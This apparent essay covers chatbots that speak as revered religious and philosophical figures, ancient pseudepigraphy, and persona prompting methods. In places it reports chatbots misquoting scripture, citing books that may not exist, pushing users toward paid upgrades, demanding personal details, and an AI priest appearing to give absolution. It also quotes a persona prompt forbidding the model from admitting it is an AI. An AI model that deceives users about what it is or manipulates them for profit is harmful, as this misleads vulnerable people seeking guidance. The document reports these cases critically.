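# Machines that speak as revered moral teachers: authority, accuracy and disclosure

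## Chatbots that speak as religious and philosophical teachers

A simulated teacher is a chatbot, synthetic voice or video that speaks in the first person as a revered religious or philosophical figure. Such systems reached the public in early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. People can now ask questions of simulated versions of Jesus, Krishna, the Buddha, Socrates and many others. The questions are often personal, about work, grief or faith.

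Fox Business' *Text With Jesus app draws thousands* reproduces a typical exchange from the phone app Text With Jesus. A user is anxious about work. The reply, under the name of Jesus, begins "Do not be anxious about anything" and then recommends taking one's requests to God with prayer and thanksgiving.

The app sends the user's message to a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict which words come next. It also sends a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which users normally do not see. In this prompt, the operator tells the model that it is Jesus, Moses or whichever figure the user has picked. The model generates a reply based on both the message and the prompt, and the app shows that reply under the figure's name. The app's developer described the instruction in Religion News Service's *New AI app lets users 'text with' Jesus and other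 biblical figures* (2023), and he told the Christian magazine Relevant that by default the model must answer with Bible quotations.

The verse about anxiety is in the Bible, but the words are Paul's, from his letter to the Philippians (4:6). Jesus teaches something similar in the Gospel of Matthew, where he tells his listeners not to worry about food and clothing. The mix-up is therefore unlikely to hurt anyone, though it could leave a user wrongly believing that Jesus spoke this sentence. In another exchange on the same app, the reply is the golden rule from Matthew 7:12, which the Gospel does attribute to Jesus. To tell which attribution is correct, a reader would already have to know which verse comes from the Gospels and which from the letters.

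### Products, makers and prices

Some of the earliest simulated teachers came from India, where individual programmers built chatbots on the Bhagavad Gita, several of them named GitaGPT. The Gita suits a chatbot because it already has the form of a consultation, in which the god Krishna, serving as charioteer, answers the warrior Arjuna's doubts just before a battle. Digital Watch's *AI becomes a new spiritual guide for worshippers in India* reports that the developer Vikas Sahu attracted thousands of users within days. The Indian news site The Quint contacted the makers of five Gita chatbots after some of the answers condoned violence.

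Catloaf Software, a small Los Angeles company, released Text With Jesus in July 2023. Its founder, Stéphane Peter, had earlier produced Text From the Founding Fathers and Text From Oscar Wilde. Foust, writing for the Christian site Crosswalk, reported that the app had more than 30 biblical characters. Peter told Fox Business that some pastors had given positive feedback on the first version but none had been directly involved in developing it. The app is free to install, and a subscription unlocks the full range of figures. Catloaf Software's store listing, *Text With Jesus*, gives prices from $2.99 to $199.99, with the highest price buying permanent access, and shows an average of 4.7 out of 5 from about 3,600 ratings.

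In June 2026, Catloaf Software announced in *Text With Jesus launches voicemail-style audio responses from biblical figures* that users could ask Jesus, Mary or an apostle for a spoken message, or turn an old text reply into audio. Peter recommended the spoken messages for moments when users want the conversation to feel "more reflective, personal, or prayerful". Each message costs one credit. Subscribers receive 30 credits a month, and anyone can buy more in packs of 10, 25 or 100. The company promises that users will hear the reply "in that figure's own voice", although it chose Mary's voice itself, since nobody knows what she sounded like.

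Just Like Me, a company in Southern California, sells video calls with an AI Jesus. Its main business is "digital twins" of celebrities and other public figures. A call costs $1.99 a minute, or $49.99 a month for 45 minutes, according to The Star's *From 'BuddhaBot' to US$1.99 chats with AI Jesus* (2026), an Associated Press report from April. The chief executive, Chris Breed, said that the company had trained its model on the King James Bible and on sermons, but did not identify the preachers. He also said that the avatar's looks were inspired by Jonathan Roumie, the actor who plays Jesus in the television series *The Chosen*. His co-founder, Jeff Tinsley, denied the Roumie connection in ChurchLeaders' *What If People Treat 'Jesus AI' Like the Real Jesus?* and called the product an "AI-powered reflection of Jesus' teachings—not Jesus himself".

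A competitor, Jesus Interactive, announced its release on Google Play on 2 November 2026. Rabey (2026), in *New Jesus avatar joins AI-powered religious app boom*, reports that the company modelled its avatar's face on the Shroud of Turin, a cloth that some Christians believe wrapped Jesus's body, and that the avatar speaks 94 languages with an Aramaic accent. Its knowledge base is the King James Bible of 1611 and a set of commentaries. The King James text is out of copyright, so using it saves the company licensing fees. The company's president, Alizabeth James, worked in entertainment and then in Beverly Hills property, and has no specialised theological training. She calls the avatar "a devotional interface" and says that it makes no theological claim.

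Universities have also built simulated teachers, apparently without commercial aims. In 2024 visitors to a chapel in Lucerne could talk to an "AI Jesus" on a screen. ABC News' *Swiss 'AI Jesus' project to bridge digital and the divine* reports that it used off-the-shelf tools, with OpenAI's GPT-4o writing the answers, OpenAI's Whisper turning speech into text, and HeyGen's avatar service providing the face and voice. Nearly 300 visitors filled in questionnaires. At Kyoto University, a monk's challenge in 2014 to help halt Buddhism's decline led the Buddhist theologian Seiji Kumagai and his team to develop BuddhaBot, which they trained solely on early Buddhist scriptures. A later version also uses ChatGPT. The Star reports that the team supplies it only on request and that a group in Bhutan has access.

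Philosophers appear mostly on general platforms. Character.AI lets users write personas for others to talk to, including Socrates and Marcus Aurelius. Catloaf sells Text With History and Text With Authors alongside its religious app, and KQED describes a product, Bible AI, that speaks as C. S. Lewis and other Christian thinkers. The sources available to developers differ by philosopher. Socrates wrote nothing, and most of the words attributed to him come from Plato and Xenophon, who disagree about him. Marcus Aurelius left a book, the *Meditations*, but he wrote it as notes to himself, whereas a chatbot may use his voice to counsel strangers.

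It is hard to establish how many people use these chatbots. Beth Singler, an anthropologist at the University of Zurich who studies religion and AI, told the Associated Press that the extent of use was unclear. *MessAIah* (2026), an essay on the website of MIT's computing college, reports that Character.AI's "Jesus Christ" has had more than 13 million conversations, and an AFP report in SpaceDaily says some religious apps have reached millions of downloads. Neither figure shows the number of regular users, because one person can hold a hundred conversations and many people download an app and never open it again.

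How operators charge affects what the chatbot does. An operator who bills by the minute earns more from longer calls. ChurchLeaders paid $24.75 for 24 minutes with the Just Like Me avatar, and several of the avatar's answers on doctrine ended with an invitation to continue, such as an offer to pray together. This may just be usual chatbot behavior, but here the user pays for the extra time. With subscriptions, the pressure is to upgrade. Graham Martin, an atheist podcaster who tried Text With Jesus, thought its answers "very good" but was alarmed when Jesus began encouraging him to buy the premium version. Other operators want converts. The Redeemed Christian Church of God, a Pentecostal church founded in Nigeria, runs a chatbot called Apostle Stephen. According to tportal's *Što se događa kada umjetna inteligencija počne govoriti u ime Boga* (2026), it would not answer a journalist's question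 about churches in Coventry until he supplied his name, email address and telephone number.

### Teachers, invented clerics and assistants

These products are easily confused with two others that raise different problems. One is a chatbot that speaks as an invented monk, priest or rabbi, whose authority comes from the clerical role. The other is an assistant that answers questions about Jesus or the Buddha in the third person.

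The most successful invented cleric is probably Yang Mun, an elderly monk in saffron who gives short talks on Instagram. EBU Spotlight's *Yang Mun* counted 2.5 million and 1 million followers on two Instagram profiles and 1.4 million on Facebook, and confirmed with Google's own detector that the videos were made with Google's AI software. His creator is Shalev Hani, a marketer in Israel. Columbia News Service's *Millions Found Comfort in a Buddhist Monk. But He Was Never Real* (2026) reports Hani's claim to have made more than $300,000 since October 2025, and by June he was claiming half a million. Yang Mun's website listed more than 7,000 e-book buyers at $10 to $50 a book, which would come to between $70,000 and $350,000. The smaller claim is therefore possible, though the sales figure also comes from the seller. Hani also charges $799 an hour to teach others how to build similar characters.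 *Is Yang Mun Real?*, an essay by a digital strategist who has worked for contemplative organisations, describes the project as a sales funnel in which the videos calm viewers and gain their trust, then lead them to an online course.

The magazine America describes another invented cleric, Rabbi Goldman, who gathered more than 1.5 million Instagram followers with videos on what Jews supposedly know about money and steered them to a $9 guide before Meta removed the account. The apologetics organisation Catholic Answers did not intend to deceive people with Father Justin, the animated AI priest it introduced in April 2024 to explain the faith. It dropped the title "Father" after critics objected to its presenting an AI as a priest. In at least one conversation, the character had heard a confession and responded with what sounded like absolution, which in Catholic teaching only a priest can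 give. The company beingAI has been more cautious, and its founder, Jeanne Lim, has so far declined to release Emi Jido, an artificial Zen priest that the human priest Jundo Cohen ordained in 2024.

The assistants include Magisterium AI, which the Rome-based company Longbeard trained on Catholic documents, and Ansari, which answers questions about Islam. ChatGPT also belongs in this group, and may matter more than any specialised product because of the volume of questions it receives. Rabey puts that volume at 70 million questions about religion a week, 22 million of them on how to interpret religious texts. Longbeard's founder, Matthew Sanders, warns against "AI wrappers", general models that a company has given a religious interface but no added religious sources. His criticism applies equally to many simulated teachers.

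This section covers machines that speak as the teacher, though some products do so only part of the time. The Just Like Me avatar has the face of Jesus and takes calls under his name, but it presents much of its doctrine in the third person. When a ChurchLeaders reporter asked whether the Bible was the word of God, it told her what "Christians believe", and when she asked about salvation, it spoke of trusting in Jesus Christ as if he were someone else. It also told her that it was "not the living Christ".

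Living teachers, unlike Jesus or Socrates, can test the chatbots that speak as them. Swami Sarvapriyananda, a Hindu monk in New York, tested a system that a project at the University of Texas had trained on more than 1,000 hours of his lectures. The magazine America reports that he thought it performed very well. It could point him to the recording in which he had made a given remark.

### Borrowed trust and two different conclusions

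Authority transfer means giving a machine's words some of the trust one gives the teacher it imitates. Breed, who sells the calls, described something like it when he said of his company's avatars, "You do feel a little accountable to the AI". The Week's *Prayer apps* reports that the head of another service, ChatwithGod, told a reporter that its users' most common question by far was whether they were really talking to God. People who ask that have not made up their minds, and how far they lean towards believing it will affect what they do with the next answer. These two accounts are weak evidence for the size of the effect, but they are reason enough to look for it.

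Drift means any departure of the simulated teaching from the sources, including invention, omission, flattening (the loss of disagreement or difficulty) and modernisation. The Just Like Me avatar named three books as sources, and ChurchLeaders could not verify that two of them exist. A reply can also be orthodox and still misreport the teacher. Foust reports that the Jesus chatbot in Text With Jesus introduced himself as the second person of the Trinity. Most Christians accept the doctrine, but theologians worked out the formula in the centuries after the Gospels were written, and Jesus never uses it in the Gospels.

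A user who reads such a reply may conclude that the advice is right, that it is what the tradition teaches, or both. A tradition here means a community's texts, commentaries, practices and recognised interpreters, together with their disagreements. The first conclusion is about how to live, and the user can test it by reasoning about the advice or trying it out. The second is a factual claim about the tradition, and it can be false even when the advice is good.

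Yang Mun's audience shows that advice can comfort people even when it misrepresents Buddhism. Dazed's *Can AI gurus answer our most burning spiritual questions?* (2026) reports that one of the videos "wasn't necessarily bad advice". Many followers say the talks make them feel better, and there is no reason to doubt them. Yet three experts who reviewed the videos for Columbia News Service found generic wellness talk with no basis in any Buddhist scripture. When the Buddhist teacher and AI scientist Nikki Mirghafori opened one for America magazine, the monk was recommending coconut water, olive oil and lime juice for back pain. A follower with a bad back will learn within days whether the drink works, but the result won't show that the remedy has no place in Buddhism. If the pain eases, the follower may become more convinced that the remedy is Buddhist.

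With a simulated teacher, the second conclusion is harder still to avoid, because the message appears under the teacher's own name. The settings can then change what that person teaches. Text With Jesus lets users ask for guidance from a particular Christian perspective, such as Catholic or evangelical, which would be sensible in an app that explains what churches believe. But here the answers come in the voice of Jesus. If a Catholic and an evangelical each ask whether faith alone is enough for salvation, a question that divided their churches in the sixteenth century, each may receive an answer that suits their own church and conclude that Jesus has settled the matter in their favour.

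## Writing in a master's name before machines

Writers were attributing new teachings to earlier teachers more than two thousand years before chatbots. Pseudepigraphy is the practice of writing a text under the name of another person, usually someone famous. The word covers very different acts. A pupil may put the founder's name on a treatise because he believes that everything he knows came from the founder, while a dealer may do so to raise its price. To tell such cases apart, one has to ask what the writer did and what he expected readers to believe.

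In *A Forger Who Was Caught*, Bart Ehrman, a historian of early Christianity, distinguishes forgery from the use of a pen name by what readers are meant to believe. If he signed one of his own books with a made-up name, he would be using a pen name, but if he signed it "Stephen King" he would be committing forgery. He also separates a forger's motive, which may be money, a grudge or the wish to promote correct teaching, from the intention, which is always to make readers believe the false name. Philip Harland, in *"Forgery" (deceit) or "pseudonymity" (admiration)*, objects to calling most such texts forgeries. He points to a 1972 article by the biblical scholar Bruce Metzger, whose list of motives also includes respect, modesty and practice in rhetoric.

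### Open fiction

Plato never speaks in his own dialogues, and Socrates leads most of them. In the *Phaedo*, which recounts Socrates' last day, the narrator names the friends who were in the prison and says he thinks Plato was ill, so readers learn early on that Plato did not hear the long arguments about the soul that follow. Other followers of Socrates also wrote such conversations, and Aristotle's *Poetics* groups them with stage mimes as a form of imitation. Aristotle also knew that Plato's character differed from the real Socrates. He writes in the *Metaphysics* that Socrates looked for definitions but did not suppose that the things defined exist separately from the world around us, whereas Plato has Socrates argue in the *Phaedo* that they do.

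Plato's first readers knew the genre, and Aristotle had spent twenty years in Plato's school, but later readers had to guess which ideas were Socrates' own. Zhmud (2019), in *What is Pythagorean in the Pseudo-Pythagorean Literature*, reports that Cicero, writing three centuries after Plato, repeats a story that Plato learned Pythagorean doctrines in Italy and then credited them to Socrates out of love for him.

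Chapter 27 of the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist collection put together over the last centuries BC, opens by explaining how its writers argue. Burton Watson, in *Zhuangzi*, translates their main device as "imputed words", meaning words attributed to historical or invented people. According to the chapter, these make up nine-tenths of the book. The writer compares the device to a father using a go-between to arrange his son's marriage, because people give more credit to praise from an outsider. He blames his audience for making him use it, since they would accept only what agreed with their own views if he spoke for himself.

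A further seven-tenths are "repeated words", the sayings of elders, which he uses "to put an end to argument". The fractions add up to more than one, so the same passage can belong to both. Watson notes that the Chinese term can also mean "weighty words". The writer gives weight only to elders who have understood the Way, and calls any other old man "a mere stale remnant of the past". *Metaphorical Language*, Legge's older translation of the same chapter, makes the main device sound more like illustration than impersonation, with arguments "borrowed from extraneous things". Watson's version fits the rest of the book better, because the book is full of invented speeches. In chapter 28, Confucius congratulates a disciple for refusing to take office. In chapter 29, he tries to reform a bandit who is eating minced human livers, and the bandit denounces him as a hypocrite. Few readers who knew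 Confucius from his own school's records could have taken either scene for a transcript.

Scholars generally credit only the first seven chapters of the *Zhuangzi* to Zhuang Zhou, the thinker it is named after. Chapter 27, which explains the use of borrowed voices, was therefore probably written by someone else in his name.

### Disciples who credited the founder

Iamblichus, a Platonist philosopher, wrote his life of Pythagoras around 300 AD, some eight centuries after Pythagoras lived. In the English text on Project Gutenberg, he praises the Pythagoreans because "they referred every thing to Pythagoras, and called it by his name". He adds that they hardly ever claimed the glory of a discovery, and that very few of them have works acknowledged as their own. Members of such a school need not be deceived, because they would understand the founder's name much as customers understand the name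 of a family firm whose founder died long ago. An outsider who bought one of the school's books would not know to read the name that way.

Zhmud dates the end of the Pythagorean school to about 350 BC and argues that none of the surviving pseudo-Pythagorean writings is older than the first century BC. Most of the writers were Platonists, probably in Alexandria, who wanted to trace the doctrines of Plato and Aristotle back to Pythagoras and his pupils. They wrote in an artificial version of Doric, the Greek dialect of the early Pythagoreans, but did not consult what those Pythagoreans had written, and Zhmud finds no authentic quotation from any of them in the texts. One forger lightly altered Aristotle's *Categories* and issued it under the name of Archytas, a Pythagorean of Plato's time. Readers concluded that Aristotle had copied Archytas. The only ancient expert known to have objected was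 Themistius, who suspected a later Aristotelian of using an old name to give a new work authority.

The claim that pupils wrote under Pythagoras' name out of love comes from Olympiodorus and his students, who were classifying false attributions at the end of antiquity. Olympiodorus decided that all the works under Pythagoras' name were spurious and attributed them to grateful disciples. He never doubted the works under the disciples' names, although most of these are also fakes on Zhmud's dating. Homage may have been the motive in some early cases that have left no trace, but for the surviving texts it is a generous guess by people who mistook some of the forgeries for genuine works.

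An enemy could also write in a master's name. Iamblichus relates that Ninon, a political opponent of the Pythagoreans in the Italian city of Croton, claimed to have discovered their secrets and had a book called the *Sacred Discourse* read out to the assembly. According to the book, Pythagoreans should revere their friends like gods and treat everyone else as animals, and one day as a bull was better than a lifetime as an ox. Ninon told the citizens that the philosophy was a conspiracy against them. He could misrepresent the teaching because his audience had no access to it.

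### The presbyter who loved Paul

The clearest case of a man who said he acted out of love and still suffered for it comes from early Christian writing. Around 200, some Christians defended women's right to teach and baptise by citing Thecla, a follower of the apostle Paul who does both in a popular story. In *Of the Power of Conferring Baptism*, a chapter of his treatise *On Baptism*, Tertullian answers that a presbyter (a priest) in the Roman province of Asia had made the story up, "as if he were augmenting Paul's fame from his own store". The presbyter confessed that he had done it out of love for Paul, and he lost his office, though he may have resigned, since the Latin verb is *decessisse*, "to have left".

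The presbyter's offence is less clear than the usual retelling suggests. In the older printed editions, Tertullian complains of writings wrongly inscribed with Paul's name. Souter (1924), in *The 'Acta Pauli' etc. in Tertullian*, collated a twelfth-century manuscript in which the *Acts of Paul* are instead "wrongly written". On that reading, the presbyter's fault was inventing events in Paul's life, and he may not have signed as Paul at all. The surviving *Acts of Paul* supports this, since most of it is a third-person story, though it includes a letter to the Corinthians under Paul's name. Tertullian also objected to the content, arguing that Paul had told women to be silent in church and so would hardly have authorised one to teach and baptise. The case is strong evidence that devotion to an apostle did not excuse inventing things about him, but weaker evidence of what ancient Christians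 thought of a false signature.

### Salvian explains why he wrote as Timothy

Forgers seldom discuss their reasons because doing so would expose them, as Lincicum observes in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Patristics*. Salvian, a presbyter of Marseille, is an exception. In the late 430s a treatise called *To the Church* appeared, attacking rich Christians who left their money to relatives and strangers instead of giving it to God. The author opened with a greeting in the style of Paul's letters and called himself Timothy, the name of a companion of Paul to whom two New Testament letters are addressed. Salonius, a bishop and former pupil of Salvian's, wrote to ask him why the treatise carried that name, and warned that people might class it among the apocrypha, the books falsely claiming apostolic origin. *Salvian, Letter 9, to Salonius* (Pearse, 2013) reproduces Salvian's reply in English. Throughout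 the letter, Salvian refers to "the writer" as if he were someone else.

Salvian begins by denying that there is a problem. The books deal with current issues, so anyone can see that a contemporary wrote them, and a work that everyone knows is not Timothy's cannot be a false Timothy. This argument should have reassured a well-informed reader in Gaul in 440, such as Salonius. He seems to have guessed the author quickly, according to an account Pearse quotes in *Closing the brothels*, but he was still worried. Later readers had less information. Pearse's *Two opinions on Salvian's Letter 9* records that in 1528 the editor Sichardus printed the treatise as the work of a Bishop Timotheus.

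Salvian next asks why anyone should care who wrote a useful book, since readers profit from the contents and "there is no profit in a name", but by that reasoning he could have left the name off.

Salvian's reasons for hiding his own name are religious. Christ told his followers to do good in secret, so that the left hand does not know what the right is doing, and Salvian considers himself the least of men. Ehrman reports some support for his sincerity from the scholar Norbert Brox, who observed that Salvian quotes himself twice elsewhere without giving his name. But humility is a reason to publish anonymously and doesn't explain why he used Timothy's name.

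Salvian is most candid in the letter when he explains that the writer used another name so that his own insignificance would not rob good advice of its authority, because "all things said are esteemed as much as is he who says them". Readers, he says, look at who wrote a text before they look at what it says. He is describing authority transfer while relying on it himself. His explanation is also hard to reconcile with his claim, a page earlier, that names are of no use to readers.

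Salvian ends by explaining why the writer chose the name Timothy. He says the writer was so scrupulous that he feared telling a lie even in a change of name, and so followed the evangelist Luke, who dedicated his two books to "Theophilus", a name that can mean love of God. "Timothy" means honour of God, so Salvian reads the title as naming the honour of God as the book's author. The parallel fails because Theophilus is the person Luke is writing to, and a symbolic name for an addressee misleads nobody about who is speaking, whereas "Timothy" replaces the author's own name.

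Ehrman also objects that if readers ignore obscure authors, a purely symbolic Timothy is as obscure as Salvian, so the name helps only if readers think of Paul's companion. In Salvian's defense, he feared that his low standing would count against the book, and an unfamiliar name would at least have removed that handicap, since readers cannot look down on a man they have never heard of. But any unfamiliar name would have served, and he chose one that his own pupil at once connected with the apostle's circle, so Ehrman has the stronger argument. The letter also omits a more worldly reason for hiding his name. Salvian was a presbyter who accused priests and even bishops of the greed he was attacking, so he had superiors to fear.

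Salvian may not have tried hard to deceive. Ehrman acknowledges that, apart from the name, the treatise contains no claim to be Timothy's, such as a memory of travelling with Paul. The letter may also have gone out with the book. Pearse (2013), in *Some notes on the transmission of Salvian's "Ad Ecclesiam" and Letter 9*, found that it precedes the treatise in both the German and the French manuscripts of the full text, and he infers that Salvian put it there. If so, readers had the explanation along with the false name, though copyists went on listing Timothy as the author. It is also uncertain whether Salonius was angry. Ehrman describes him as "upset and incensed", but Eva Sanford, who translated Salvian in 1930, writes only that he feared a confusion. Salonius's letter is lost, and Salvian's reply thanks him warmly.

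### The Zohar and the price of a name

Money was the alleged motive for attributing the Zohar, the central book of Jewish mysticism, to an ancient rabbi. Moses de León circulated it in Spain in the late thirteenth century as the teaching of Simeon bar Yochai, who lived in the second century. Isaac of Acre, a mystic who reached Spain in 1305, was suspicious because he had never heard of the book in the Holy Land. According to the Jewish Encyclopedia's *Isaac ben Samuel of Acre*, Moses swore to him that he had an ancient copy at home in Avila, but died before he could return to show it. Isaac went to Avila and heard that Moses' widow had denied that the copy existed and said her husband wrote the book out of his own head. She had asked him why he gave it another man's name. In the version by the nineteenth-century historian Heinrich Graetz, available on LitRes, he answered that it would have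 earned nothing under his own name, but had brought in a good income under Simeon's.

The report reached us by a poor route. Isaac heard the story from a man in Avila, who was repeating what a rich neighbour's wife had learned from the widow. Isaac's chronicle has since disappeared. An extract survives because Abraham Zacuto copied it into a history of the rabbis, but printers left it out for centuries after the first edition. Segula's *The Quest for the Source* dates that edition to 1510, and the Portuguese Jewish News' *Moments in the Land of Israel* dates it to 1556. The extract breaks off just before Isaac gives his verdict. Other people he asked had vouched for the book's age, and in his later writings he treated it as Simeon's. One detail favours the widow. As Isaac tells it, the neighbour's wife had offered to marry her son to the widow's daughter in return for the ancient manuscript,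 so the family lost a wealthy match by admitting that there was none.

The widow is the only source for the commercial motive, but there is other evidence for the late date. The Seforim Blog (2012) quotes Joseph Hertz, an Orthodox rabbi, who rejected Simeon's authorship because the Zohar explains Spanish words, quotes the eleventh-century poet Gabirol and mentions the Crusades. Some modern scholars, following Yehuda Liebes, think that a circle of mystics wrote the book together, which would make it more like the work of a school than one man's fraud. Graetz thought that mystics embraced the book because their doctrine had spread widely with almost no ancient authority behind it, and Simeon's name supplied that authority.

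### Pseudo-Dionysius and the cost of being found out

A false name can shape a tradition for a thousand years. Around 500 an unknown Christian, probably Syrian, wrote a set of Greek works under the name of Dionysius the Areopagite, the Athenian whom Paul converts in the Book of Acts. He took more trouble over the disguise than Salvian did, addressing treatises to Timothy, writing to the apostle John in exile on Patmos, and recalling how the sky went dark at the Crucifixion. But his philosophy comes from Proclus, a pagan Platonist who died in 485.

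When one party of Christians cited the works attributed to Dionysius at a conference in Constantinople in 532, Bishop Hypatius of Ephesus objected that earlier theologians would surely have quoted them if they were genuine. His argument was good but made little difference. Commentators explained the difficulties away, Latin translations followed in the ninth century, and monks in Paris identified the author with their own patron saint, Denis. Thomas Aquinas wrote a commentary on *The Divine Names*, the treatise on how human words can apply to God, and by one count cited Dionysius about 1,700 times. Aquinas noticed the Platonic style and did not treat the works as scripture, but he believed their author was a pupil of Paul.

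Dante makes the reasoning explicit. Dionysius and Pope Gregory the Great had ranked the orders of angels differently, and in the *Paradiso* Gregory reaches heaven, sees that Dionysius was right and smiles at his own mistake. Beatrice, who is guiding Dante, tells him not to be surprised that a mortal knew such things, because someone who had seen heaven had told Dionysius. She means Paul, who wrote of being caught up into paradise. The only reason she gives for preferring Dionysius is his supposed connection to Paul, which was false.

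Lorenzo Valla revived the doubts in the 1450s, and Erasmus put them into print half a century later. In 1520 Luther called Dionysius more of a Platonist than a Christian and advised readers to leave him alone. Catholic scholars continued to defend the works until 1895, when Hugo Koch and Josef Stiglmayr independently showed that their discussion of evil depends on Proclus. After that nobody could argue as Beatrice does, but the rest of his influence survived because his ideas had become part of what Christians teach. The Orthodox churches still honour him as a saint. Philosophers still study his argument that we come closer to God by denying descriptions of God than by adding them, and one can assess that argument without knowing who made it.

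### Deceit or homage

Scholars still disagree about whether these writers were deceiving their readers. In *Forgery and Counterforgery*, which covers Christian texts of the first four centuries, Ehrman argues that the forgers mainly wanted their views accepted as apostolic. He counts nearly half the books of the New Testament as making a false claim about their author, according to the publisher's description on the National Humanities Center's site. Lincicum, who reviewed the book favourably, thinks that figure is somewhat high. Many scholars had argued that ancient readers knew the convention and so were not deceived, or did not mind. Ehrman replies that ancient readers condemn the practice whenever they discuss it. He compares it to cheating in exams, which is common but which nobody defends.

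His best evidence, to my mind, would be the forgers' own craft; Lincicum gives good examples of it.

In the second letter to Timothy, "Paul" asks his friend to bring the cloak he left at Troas, and in the second letter of Peter, "Peter" remembers being on the mountain when Jesus was transfigured. The cloak is there to make readers think that Paul is writing, since a disciple who only wanted to pass on his master's teaching would not need to mention it.

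Harland bases his case on how common the practice was and on the fact that writers nearly always borrowed the names of people they admired. His model is the later Pythagoreans, who wrote as they imagined Pythagoras would if he were still alive. He later narrowed the claim, writing that motives are hard to establish and that historians should judge case by case instead of assuming a crime. That is sensible, but Ehrman's main point still holds, because a writer can revere Paul and also intend readers to believe that Paul wrote the letter. Tertullian's presbyter combined devotion with invention in this way. Lincicum suggests how such people may have justified themselves. Plato had allowed rulers to lie for their subjects' good, and many people thought it acceptable for a doctor to deceive a patient.

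The case that people who wrote in a founder's name were continuing his work is stronger for ancient Israel. In *Pseudonymity and Canon* (1986), David Meade argued that putting a text under a prophet's name was primarily a claim to a place in his tradition, rather than a statement about who wrote it. His best example is the Book of Isaiah. Isaiah lived in the eighth century BC, but from chapter 40 the book addresses Jews in exile in Babylon and names the Persian king Cyrus, who ruled in the sixth. Whoever added these chapters never writes "I, Isaiah" and invents no personal memories for him.

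In *Seconding Sinai* (2003), Hindy Najman made a related argument about Moses. She describes a "discourse tied to a founder", in which later writers rework the law and present the result as what Moses received, much as later Marxists or Freudians develop their founder's thought under his name. Deuteronomy has Moses himself restrict sacrifice to a single place, whereas an older law in Exodus allows altars in many. Jewish scribes kept both laws, which suggests that they saw the new one as an extension of the old and were not trying to pass off a replacement. This does not show what the first audience thought. In the Second Book of Kings, a priest finds a law book in the Temple, which many scholars identify with an early form of Deuteronomy. King Josiah evidently takes the book to be old, since he tears his clothes because his ancestors had disobeyed it.

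A disputed passage of Porphyry, a Platonist of the third century AD, bears on both positions but survives only in Arabic. According to Ad Fontes' *Literary Authenticity in Porphyry*, Porphyry counts 80 books by Pythagoras and 200 by his disciples, then calls all 280 authentic books of Pythagoras. Armin Baum concludes that ancient readers could accept a text as a teacher's if the content was faithful, even when the words were someone else's. Ehrman disputes Baum's reading. Zhmud adds a reason for caution, since Porphyry elsewhere repeats the view that no book by Pythagoras survived. Even on Baum's reading, Porphyry condemns books that "dishonest men" had fabricated in Pythagoras' name, so writing for the master was acceptable only if the writers were really his disciples and reported his teaching.

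Ehrman's claim that ancient readers always condemned the practice is therefore a little too strong. Iamblichus clearly admired it, and people who accept a custom rarely have reason to write about it, so the surviving comments will tend to be about scandals. But Ehrman's account of the intention is persuasive for a letter full of invented personal details. Meade and Najman explain a different kind of text, which a community expanded over generations without inventing a private life for its founder.

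### From forged books to generated replies

Salvian's remark about readers largely applies to chatbots too. An operator who gives a general language model the name of Jesus is counting on people to attend to whom they are reading. Chatbots can also be anachronistic in the same way as the older writings. The false Archytas taught Aristotle's ideas and the false Dionysius taught those of Proclus, and the chatbot that introduced itself as the second person of the Trinity likewise gave Jesus the language of a later age.

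Many simulated teachers are closer to Plato's open fiction than to the letters of "Paul", because the user has downloaded an app and usually knows that a machine is answering. But a label protects only the people who see it. Salvian's explanation probably appeared at the front of his book, and an editor still printed the book as the work of a Bishop Timotheus. A screenshot of a chatbot's reply can lose its label within hours.

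The ancient forgeries were also fixed and public. Salonius could question Salvian about a book both had read, and Hypatius, Valla and Stiglmayr could examine the same works of Dionysius, centuries apart. That is how scholars came to detect false attributions. A chatbot's reply appears on one person's phone, and the next person to ask gets a different one, so there may be no second reader to notice if a reply misreports the Buddha.

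Salvian believed the argument of his treatise, that the rich should give their property away, and a reader who recognized "Timothy" as a pseudonym could still argue with him. When a chatbot advises someone in the voice of Jesus, the advice has no such author. The developer has written the instructions but not the advice, and may never see it. Ehrman and Harland disagree about a writer's intention, but no writer intended the chatbot's particular sentence. One can still ask what the operator who set up the persona intended, and whether good intentions would excuse it, but the answer will not reveal what the reply was meant to teach.

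The ancient writers borrowed a master's name to help persuade readers who might resist what they had to say. The *Zhuangzi* contains the complaint that people accept only what they already agree with, and Salvian was telling wealthy families to disinherit their heirs. A chatbot's user can rephrase the question, change the denomination in the settings or ask again until the teacher agrees, so the master's name can now lend authority to opinions the user already held.

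## How a language model takes on a teacher's voice

Commercial language models speak by default as a helpful assistant, the character familiar from ChatGPT. A developer who wants a model to speak as Jesus or Socrates has to replace that character, or persona. Of the four common ways to do this, the simplest adds a few sentences to the model's input, and the most extensive retrains the model from a written description of the new character.

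*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) compared all four methods. It tested personas of ten historical figures, including Darwin, Thucydides and Marie Curie, and five general types, such as an Athenian chronicler. The main model was Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in 2024. None of the historical figures founded a religion, but an operator would use the same methods for someone who did.

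### A system prompt

The researchers' system prompt for Darwin gives his name, places him in Victorian England around 1882 and describes him as a "careful, evidence-driven naturalist". It lists things he cannot know, such as DNA, and tells the model never to break character or mention that it is an AI. The prompt changes only the text the model works from, not its weights, which are the billions of numbers set in training that determine how it responds. The model therefore returns to its usual assistant voice as soon as the operator removes the prompt.

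Sturgeon and colleagues tested how fully a model had adopted each persona by asking five questions about identity, such as the speaker's name and birthplace, and five open questions, including what the speaker would do as ruler of the world. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, graded the replies. With the prompt alone, Llama answered as the right person every time on the identity questions, but its replies to the open questions averaged only 59 out of 100 for being in character. Without any persona, they scored about 5. A prompt alone is therefore enough for a model to answer with the persona's name, but much of the assistant's outlook remains.

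A model easily drops a character it has been given only in a prompt. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) told three small models to ignore any role-play and answer as their real selves. When the character came only from a system prompt, the models often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant.

### Example dialogues

A developer can also put sample questions and answers into the prompt for the model to continue in the same style, which again leaves the weights unchanged. Sturgeon and colleagues tried an unusually hard version of this, in which the sample answers gave biographical details in the first person but never the person's name. With four examples, the model almost never took on the right identity. With ten it did so a quarter of the time, and with 32 half the time. That average covers rates from 80 to 100% for the more famous figures down to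 zero for obscure ones. The examples evidently worked by pointing the model to someone who already appeared often in its training text, so the method should suit Jesus better than a little-known Zen master.

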